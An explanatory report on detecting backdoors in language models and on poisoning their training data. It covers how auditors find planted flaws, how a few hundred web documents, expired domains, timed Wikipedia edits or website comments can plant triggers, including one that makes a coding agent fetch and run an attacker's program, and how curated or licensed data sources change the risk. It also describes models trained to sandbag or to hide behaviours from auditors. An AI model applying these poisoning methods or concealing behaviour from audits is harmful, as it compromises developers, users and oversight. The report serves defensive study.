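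Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short, narrow round of extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this alters a small, recognisable part of the model's internal activity. A bad tendency that grew gradually during the main training could be more spread out. Planted flaws could instead be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might plan it in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it.

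Test models also have real flaws that nobody planted. TrojAI's detectors often flagged clean models that had learned false shortcuts from their data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. The programme called these shortcuts "natural trojans", since an attacker can sometimes exploit them like planted triggers. In the competition these flags counted as errors, but a real auditor would want to report the flaws. AuditBench has a similar problem, because the researchers did not remove the Llama model's existing quirks. An agent that uses its ten guesses on real flaws gets no credit for them.

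There is some direct evidence that the methods carry over to commercial models. When Anthropic used its conversational agent to assess Claude 4, the agent found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. The agent's success rate in that assessment is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's flaws.

A developer could test the auditors by planting flaws in copies of the model and giving them those copies alongside the original. If the auditors found most of the planted flaws and raised few false alarms, a clean verdict on the original would be much stronger evidence that it is sound. It would still be weak evidence against kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to plant.

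### What auditors gain from weights and training data

The need to detect backdoors is a strong reason to give auditors a model's weights. Weight analysis is impossible without them, and trigger reconstruction normally needs them to calculate how to change the input. BAIT is a partial exception, since its developers also tested it on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's customisation service.

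An earlier, clean version of the model can also help. When a developer has further trained someone else's model, subtracting the original weights leaves only what the later training changed. This subtraction raised one detector's score from 0.90 to 0.96 in TrojAI's 2022 object-detection round, and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. It did not improve results in the difficult 2023 object-detection round. An auditor should still ask for the earlier version, because a developer that has kept it can easily supply it.

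Access to the weights helped auditors find hidden abilities mainly by letting them train the model. Taylor and colleagues' auditors could examine the model's internal activity in the first phase, and they lost badly. A developer could offer the same benefit without handing over the weights by letting auditors train a copy on its own servers.

AuditBench suggests that auditors can detect much odd or dishonest behaviour without access to a model's weights. Its three best tools needed only functions that an ordinary chat window lacks: writing the beginning of the model's answer, having the model continue plain text, or making it write the user's next message. Developers could give auditors these functions with little risk that the weights would be stolen. AuditBench is also the fairest comparison of access so far, because the same agent tried every tool, whereas the four teams in the 2025 game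 were different people. It may still understate the value of the weights to a skilled human team with time to learn the tools.

There is much less evidence about training data. TrojAI largely left the data out because its scenario involved a buyer who could not see it. Auditors searched the data in only one of these experiments, the 2025 game, which did not isolate how much the search contributed.

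AuditBench indirectly supports giving auditors access to the training data. One of its hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and no tool that examined the model's internal activity helped. But when the agent used a tool that made models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because the training conversations had included such users. The agent found the behaviour this way in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the milder training against confession. The tool worked by recovering traces of the training data, so an auditor who had the data could have searched it for the company's name instead.

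Such a search is most practical for the later rounds of training, which use far less text than pretraining. When an AuditBench model was trained on conversations, it learned its behaviour from 6,000 of them, half of which were ordinary chat. A small team could read a good sample in a few days. For pretraining data, the auditor must either know what to search for or rely on provenance records.

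## How a small amount of outside text can plant a backdoor

Anyone can publish text on the web, but an attacker also has to get that text into somebody's training data. Carlini and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), showed that this was feasible for ten popular datasets and described two attacks that guarantee the attacker's material a place in the data. One is to buy a web domain that a dataset lists. The other is to edit a page on a site that dataset builders copy at particular times, such as Wikipedia, just before they copy it. The edit stays in the dataset even if a moderator soon removes it from the site.

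In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. It was also unclear how much poisoned text an attacker would need. Earlier experiments had assumed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models would be safer under that assumption, because developers train them on more text and few attackers could supply 0.1 percent of it.

### About 250 documents at every model size

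In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, normally about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data.

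The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors appear only once a model has learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

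The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. As a share of the largest models' training data, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

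This is about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-weight model, the same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the data. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the larger dataset, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of this length.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

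One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. A rare trigger also hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents would still be enough for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens. If they were, the poisoned share would be about 0.000004 percent.

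Souly and colleagues did not check whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining the model they had backdoored to switch to German, this time on clean text, the backdoor slowly became less reliable.

### From a website's comments to the training data

In these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would need a web crawler to collect the documents and the developer's filters to keep them, and the filters discard most of what the crawler collects. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted as a comment on someone else's website passes both steps.

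The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and replaced real comments with their own, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the published filtering software for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

They found comments on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 sampled pages. On those pages, the planted comment survived the conversion to plain text 71.9 percent of the time. The filters then kept 5.5 percent of the pages that remained. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

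0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. To place 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300. Graf and colleagues consider even 190,000 achievable with automated posting.

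The true rate could be much lower for a commercial model. Many sites block automated comments in ways that don't show up in archived pages, and large AI companies have their own crawlers and filters. It is also unclear whether 250 comments would be enough, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

How outsiders plant text also affects whether crawlers collect it. Advertisements are another way to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that typical crawlers do not capture the text of automatically placed ads.

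They also trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This plants a general bias rather than a backdoor, because the bias needs no trigger. When 0.1 percent of the training tokens were poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. Training on clean instructions then cut the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

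### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a developer's later training did not clean up a poisoned model, although the previous result suggests that it might. The team, which included researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, built agents that carry out requests by typing commands into a computer.

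Models of three sizes were pretrained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of which was poisoned. Each model then went through three rounds of clean training. The first used worked examples, the second pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and the third reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The poisoned text was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

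The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without further action by the attacker. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

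| Model size (weights) | File path: at least one of 32 answers | File path: single answers | Rare string: at least one of 32 answers | Rare string: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's best-known figure is that 92.7 percent of requests produced the command in at least one of 32 answers. This measure suits an attacker whose trigger comes up many times across many users. For one person making one request, the relevant figure is 50.9 percent, which is still alarming. The researchers looked for the command in the agents' output and did not count programs that actually ran. However, an AI model judged a sample of the file-path commands and found that 98.5 percent would have worked.

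Clean training barely changed the largest model's response rate to file paths, which was 92.0 percent after the first round and 92.7 percent after the last. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. The finished agents never issued the command on a standard set of requests without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

These results do not confirm that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor of this kind. Here, 0.1 percent of the data meant roughly half a million short documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at all three model sizes. With 2,500, the largest model responded to the rare string in 1.4 percent of requests when given 32 tries at each, and in 0.07 percent of single answers.

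Hu and colleagues also tried 50,000 documents with the rare string at each model size, with more clean text for larger models. The success rates over 32 tries were 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. These rates fit neither a fixed number of documents nor a fixed percentage of the training text. But each rate comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs with identical settings. In the main experiment, the middle-sized model's three runs ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent for file paths.

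Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues'. Still, the number required probably depends on the behaviour. A few hundred documents can teach a model to produce gibberish, but teaching it a harmful action that persists through later training seems to take many more.

Other experiments differ on how well backdoors persist through later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90 percent of the time until clean preference training switched it off. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), harmless reinforcement learning strengthened a backdoor that had been almost inactive. A developer who tested for that backdoor before the reinforcement learning could easily have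 missed it.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues' larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor, whereas Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more of their bias. Graf and colleagues' smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after instruction training, and their two largest kept under 15 percent. Perhaps instruction training corrects a general bias because it covers many ordinary questions, but leaves a backdoor in place because the trigger never appears in the training. Neither team tested this explanation. For now, a developer cannot count on later training to remove a backdoor, or assume that a larger model is less vulnerable to one.

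### Poisoned fine-tuning data and downloaded models

A company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it faces two more risks, because either the model or the fine-tuning examples may be poisoned. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

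Fine-tuning data is easier to check than pretraining data, but poisoning it also takes fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made an older model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. The attacker must first get access, perhaps by publishing a useful-looking dataset or getting hired by a contractor. Souly and colleagues say there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web. Some fine-tuning data comes from recordings of another AI agent at work, and if someone tampered with that agent's environment, the recordings can contain poisoned examples.

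Clean data does not help if the downloaded model is already compromised. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent without any poisoned text, by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could detect the unusual edits.

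### How far the experiments apply to commercial models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Leading commercial models are far larger and are trained differently. For example, many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how that stage would affect a backdoor. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but they are extrapolating from three small model sizes.

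The planted behaviours were also simple: gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are all easy to learn and recognise. A more worrying backdoor would make a coding agent insert subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues did not test this, so their results do not show how many documents such a backdoor would take.

There is little public evidence of such attacks on deployed frontier models. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the agent experiment, cautions that the experiment does not show that commercial agents generally contain such backdoors. But the lack of known cases is only modest reassurance. A backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), so a successful attack might go unnoticed for a long time.

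Many attackers also have easier options, such as prompt injection, which lets them target an agent that people already use and see the result immediately. Someone who poisons a web page must wait for a developer to crawl it and train a new model, and cannot be sure that the text got through the filters. Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker who wants a hidden way into many copies of a model.

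### Defences, and what each one misses

The defence best suited to the 2023 attacks is to keep a fixed copy of the data and check it with checksums. A checksum is a digital fingerprint that almost any change to a file will alter, so anyone who downloads a file can compare its checksum with the publisher's and reject the file if the two differ. This stops an attacker who buys a domain after the publisher made the list. Carlini and colleagues supplied code that added these checks to the most popular download tool for web-scale datasets.

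A checksum shows only that a file has not changed, so it does not protect against text that was already poisoned when the publisher recorded the checksum. Checking against it also rejects pages whose owners have made innocent edits. Publishing a full copy of the data would avoid losing those pages, but cost, privacy and legal restrictions prevent many publishers from doing so.

Carlini and colleagues recommended copying pages from sites such as Wikipedia in a random order, so that an attacker could not predict when to edit a page. Alternatively, dataset builders could hold back new edits for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. The second method works only if moderators notice the problem, but a planted statement in ordinary technical prose may look harmless to them, and many websites have no moderators.

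Provenance records let a developer treat text differently depending on its source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. Removing comments would block the route they studied while keeping the main text of each page, but it would not stop an attacker who publishes poisoned text as an article on their own website. Provenance records also help after an attack comes to light, because the developer can find everything else from the same source, though they cannot show that a trusted source is free of tampering.

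Filtering has to be extremely accurate when a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99 percent of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can submit 25,000, which is tedious but feasible with automated tools. Filters can also reject clean documents. If 260 billion tokens made up 260 million documents, a filter that wrongly rejected 1 percent of the clean ones would discard about 2.6 million of them to remove a few hundred poisoned ones.

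Existing filters mostly look for poor writing, spam and the wrong language. In Graf and colleagues' test, the filters kept 5.5 percent of the pages with planted comments and 7.2 percent of those with the original comments, so they barely distinguished them. Conversations between a user and an assistant are easier to filter out because of their format, and Hu and colleagues found that they were also much less effective as poison. With the largest model and the file-path trigger, documents that imitated conversations succeeded in 3.2 percent of requests over 32 tries, compared with 92.7 percent for ordinary prose.

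Some developers use an AI model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. A rewriter meant to preserve a page's meaning will tend to preserve its false claims too.

Deduplication removes repeated text, so if an attacker posts the same document thousands of times, it removes the extra copies. It misses documents that make the same point in different words, which an AI model can produce cheaply. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test because each planted comment was on a different page.

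A developer can also search the data for triggers. This works well when someone already knows the trigger, and a search for strange recurring strings might find an unknown one, but an ordinary file path would not stand out. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the trigger never appeared in the training data, so even a perfect search of the text would have failed. The developer can instead search the finished model for a backdoor, but this method has the weaknesses that the TrojAI competition exposed.

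Random sampling, which Chinese rules require, is a poor way to find so few documents. If 250 of 260 million documents were poisoned, a person who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding any of them. Training a small test model on a 1 percent sample would be little better, because the sample would contain only two or three poisoned documents. Sampling is far more useful for finding common problems, such as a source that is full of spam.

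Hu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee clean data and regard checks on an agent's actions as the more practical defence. A separate program can block a suspicious command or hold it for a person to approve, even if the trigger is unknown. Limiting the agent's access also helps, as it does against prompt injection. These checks would do much less against a chatbot with a planted bias, since its answers contain no commands to block.

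## Training only on openly licensed text, and what replacing outside data costs

A developer that cannot reliably filter out poisoned text can be more selective about where its text comes from. The most thorough public attempt to do this, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), was a response to copyright disputes. It presents 8 terabytes of text that anyone may legally reuse, along with two models, called Comma, trained only on that text. The Comma models are a good test of how well a model can perform without unlicensed web pages, but a weaker guide to security, because the team checked the text for ownership and quality, not for tampering.

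### How the team chose the text

The team followed the Open Definition, a standard which requires that anyone be free to use, change and share a work for any purpose. Many Creative Commons and software licences meet this standard, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not. The team also included public-domain works, such as American books published before 1929. The 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, program code, wikis and transcripts of YouTube videos.

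A stated licence can be wrong because someone who does not own a work may republish it under an open licence, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". The team therefore used only sources where it was confident that the owner had supplied the licence, and rejected several popular datasets. It also disregarded open licences that cover only a collection, such as those of the web datasets Dolma and FineWeb, because the copyright in each page still belongs to its author. The team avoided AI-generated text too, because it is legally unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be openly licensed.

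Web pages took a lot of manual work. The team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with an open Creative Commons notice. Some notices covered only a photograph, so people checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept those where everything was openly licensed. EleutherAI, one of the research groups involved, says in its announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, that curation took two years. Some mistakes probably remain. For instance, a public-domain government report can quote a copyrighted book.

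Cleaning cut the raw data from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. About four-fifths of the removed data was code, because the team kept only well-documented code in common programming languages. Other filters removed text that was not in English, badly scanned pages, toxic passages and near-duplicates.

### How Comma scored

At about four bytes per token, 1.8 terabytes is roughly 460 billion tokens, less than half the 1 trillion the team needed for its training run. The team made up the difference by repeating the better sources up to six times. It used only a quarter of the patents, which are plentiful but don't read like ordinary English. It trained a second model on 2 trillion tokens by going through the same mixture about twice, and some sources appeared up to 16 times.

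Both models have 7 billion weights. Kandpal and colleagues compared them with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and HumanEval here measures the share of programming problems a model solves within ten tries. The last column is the average score on the nine tests that do not involve code.

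| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU | HumanEval | All 11 tests | Without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 76.2 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 72.6 | 40.3 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 62.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 76.2 | 45.8 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 74.1 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
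| Comma | 2 trillion | 64.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |

The smaller Comma run had the highest overall average in its group, and the larger one came second to DeepSeekLLM, largely because Comma is strong at programming. On the other nine tests, it was about 1 point behind Llama 1 and 1.5 points behind Llama 2, a small loss for giving up nearly all of the ordinary web.

However, the rival models came out in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become much better at selecting web text. A smaller experiment gives a fairer estimate of how much the licence rule lowers performance. The team trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8 percent, against 43.7 percent for the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web dataset. None of the tests involved code, so the averages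 don't reflect one of the main strengths of Comma's data.

The limited supply of open text matters more for larger training runs. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3 percent on the same 11 tests. Training on that many tokens would mean going through the cleaned Common Pile almost 80 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. The supply is growing, though. About half of the Common Pile's text from sources with reliable dates was created after the start of 2020.

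### What the open text leaves out

On HellaSwag, Comma scored 10 to 15 points below most of the models it was compared with. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that scores on this test depend heavily on training text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. Such text is scarce in the Common Pile because people rarely publish it under an open licence. The informal writing in the dataset is largely technical, such as programmers' discussions. News made up only 0.04 percent of the training mixture, and the collection stops in late 2024.

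The team also removed most non-English text. Common Corpus, an open dataset of similar size, covers more languages but has much less English. The model trained on it averaged 37.6 percent in the small experiment, whose tests were in English.

Stricter licence rules leave even less text to train on. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a mainly Dutch dataset that excludes "share-alike" works, whose licences require adaptations to carry the same terms. If a court decided that a model is an adaptation of its training data, those terms could apply to the model. The rule excludes Wikipedia, a share-alike source that most developers want. In medicine, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found that only 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles in one biomedical dataset had licences that met its similarly strict rule.

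### Apertus keeps the web but honours opt-outs

The Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre use a less restrictive rule for their Apertus models. They train on public web pages unless the site's owner has objected through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. If an owner opts out this year, they also drop copies of the page from earlier crawls. Much of the text is "open" only in the sense that anyone can download it, and most of these pages would not count as openly licensed by Kandpal and colleagues' standard.

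The first version of Apertus came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which can also process images and sound. The table compares the larger Apertus models, before fine-tuning, with OLMo 3, whose developers also publish its training data, and Qwen3.5, for which Alibaba released only the weights. Each score is the average of several tests, in percent.

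| Model | Weights | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, maths and code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 68.1 | 44.4 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 69.8 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 67.7 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 73.3 | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

Apertus 1.5 is close to Qwen3.5 in multilingual tests but far behind in knowledge and reasoning, despite having more than twice as many weights. Other training choices clearly matter, so it would be a mistake to blame this gap mainly on the opt-outs. OLMo 3, whose training data is also public, does better than Apertus in reasoning with less than half the weights. The Swiss team also gave its larger model only half the additional training it had planned, to free computing time for its next project.

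On HellaSwag, the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus 1.5 scored 78.1 percent, about 1 point below Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, while the two Comma models scored about 12 to 14 points below their Llama counterparts. This suggests that training on ordinary web pages fills the gap in everyday knowledge, even when the developer honours opt-outs.

### What honouring opt-outs costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how honoring opt-outs affects model performance. They took a large dataset of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8 percent. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the full dataset and one on the reduced dataset, using 100 billion tokens for each model.

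On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full data averaged 42.5 percent and the one trained without opted-out data averaged 42.8 percent. The largest difference on any test was 5.3 points in favour of the reduced data, probably by chance. The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average was 42.6 percent. News sites apparently contribute little that a model cannot learn elsewhere, partly because other sites republish their articles.

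The model trained on the reduced data did worse in some narrower areas: facts from tables and lists, false statements written to mislead it, and medicine. When the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and put the blocked medical sites back for the last stage of training, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and its score on another set of questions about health and science rose from 44.5 to 46.9 percent.

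These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the loss from excluding data could grow if more owners opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found opt-outs from AI training on only 1.33 percent of the reachable sites in its sample. Fan and colleagues' figure was 8 percent, but they counted tokens rather than sites, and the sites that block crawlers include several large publishers.

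The filtering method can affect how much data is lost more than the opt-outs themselves do. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues found that removing sites known to have opted out would remove about 2 percent of the data, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt file was already in their database would remove about 96 percent. A law that required proof of permission would therefore leave developers with far less data than one that required them to respect objections.

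### A licence does not show that a text is sound

A licence only grants the right to use a text. An attacker who writes a poisoned page owns the copyright in it and can validly release it under an open licence.

Many of the best open sources are also sites that the public can write on. In the 1-trillion-token run, Comma's mixture included these:

- Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites: 13.5 percent
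- Wikipedia and its sister sites: 8.6 percent
- discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub: 6.1 percent
- other wikis: 1.4 percent
- public chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system: 0.8 percent

Together, these sites make up about 30 percent of the training text. Moderators watch some of them closely, but Carlini and colleagues showed that a well-timed edit to Wikipedia can still reach a dataset.

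The shortage of open text adds a poisoning risk, because the team repeated most of these sources six times and the model would train six times on any page planted in them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If each repetition counted as a new document, an attacker would need only about 42 pages. Repeated copies may well be less effective than distinct documents, but they are unlikely to help the defender.

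The Common Pile team's checks give some protection. People approved the websites and YouTube channels by hand, so someone who starts a new website and puts an open licence on it will probably not get it into the dataset. The training data is also public, so anyone can search it for a trigger that comes to light, whereas only the developer can search a secret dataset. Honouring opt-outs gives no such protection, because an attacker wants crawlers to visit and will not block them. In Fan and colleagues' data, removing the sites that had opted out slightly lowered the share of news and raised the share of personal blogs.

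A developer could exclude every source that the public can edit. KL3M gives a rough idea of how this would affect performance. The dataset rejects share-alike works and therefore consists almost entirely of government documents. In the small experiment, the model trained on it averaged 36.2 percent, the lowest of all. Government documents differ from wikis in many other ways, though, so the lack of publicly edited text is only part of the explanation.

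*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats each data source as a dependency, like a software library that someone else maintains. Software libraries usually have version numbers, but even a trusted website or data vendor can change its content without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a developer will miss such changes unless it records the state of each source when it collects the data.

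### The substitutes compared

A developer that wants less text from strangers has several alternatives, and most of them replace one outside party with another.

| Source of data | Who could tamper with it | Main cost | Coverage | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | Anyone, where the public can edit | Checking licences | Strong in science and code, weak in everyday life | Almost any developer |
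| Web pages, minus opt-outs | Anyone with a website | Filtering | Very broad, weaker in medicine | Almost any developer |
| In-house writing | Employees | Wages | Narrow | Large companies, in small amounts |
| Licensed archives | The publisher's staff | Fees and negotiation | Deep in a few subjects | Well-funded companies |
| Model-written text | Whoever controls the writing model or its training data | Computing time | Whatever the model knows | Most developers, if the terms allow it |
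| Paid contractors | Contractors, or intruders at the supplier | Expert wages | Specialist tasks | Mainly the leading companies |

Writing training text in-house gives a developer the most control, but Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of pretraining text even low wages would cost billions of dollars. It is more realistic for fine-tuning, where a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour. Records of a product's own use are cheaper, but they are in-house only in a legal sense, because users wrote much of the text and some of those users may be attackers.

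Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a developer with a limited budget should license medical literature before news archives, at least if it wants the model to know more. But licences can end. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) cites the archive of the Finnish news agency STT, whose full-text licence ended in February 2025. A developer that relied on such an archive might have to train its next model without it.

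### Text written by other models

Model-written text is cheap and can cover almost any subject, which makes it attractive to small projects. However, a model trained to imitate another model's answers will tend to learn that model's mistakes, its political slant and the topics it avoids. A general bias is likely to pass on more easily than a backdoor, because only the bias shows up in ordinary answers.

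Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model on written reasoning produced by larger models. This raised its mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered its scores on two instruction-following tests by 12 to 14 points, mainly because about a quarter of the model's own reasoning fell into repetition and never reached an answer.

The project also depends on outside models to judge its answers, although its Swiss developers publish their data and control their own computers. In preference training, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored the answers, and Apertus was trained to produce the kind that scored well. A Qwen model also judged how well the smaller Apertus followed the project's published charter of values. A version trained with Apertus's own criticism matched the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2 percent against 67.4 percent, but the team chose the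 outside judge because the self-criticism version lost about 3 percent in mathematics.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a Tamil language model, also reports licensing problems. One translated dataset had a licence that permits commercial use, but the model-written original forbids it. The project used text extracted from scanned pages with software from two Indian companies, whose terms restrict training on the output. The developers asked for permission, but neither company had given it by 26 October 2026.

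### Buying from contractors: Scale AI and Mercor

Leading developers buy much of their fine-tuning data from companies that recruit lawyers, doctors, programmers and other experts to write and rate answers. Scale AI was the largest of these suppliers and had long worked for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to a Chinese summary of American press reports (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). In June 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, which left Scale's other customers with a supplier partly owned by a competitor. This was a problem even if nobody tampered with the data, because the tasks a developer sends to contractors can reveal what its next model is bad at and how it plans to fix this.

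Customers that left Scale AI still had to buy the work elsewhere. Mercor, founded in 2023, is one supplier, and its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, which would be roughly $400 million in six months. Few universities or public projects could pay for expert work on this scale. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first Swiss model, credits a grant from the national supercomputing centre, and the team relied heavily on public datasets and other models for fine-tuning.

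In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders get in through software or services that the victim relies on. Cesarano and Monperrus describe one such attack from early 2026, in which intruders published a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to AI models. It stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. 茄子 reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the March attack and had not resumed it by July. Even a developer with excellent security therefore depends on the security of its suppliers.

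The attack does not seem to have hurt Mercor's business much. Its revenue for the half-year was 70 percent higher than a year earlier, and by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Other customers may have been satisfied with its response or had no good alternative.

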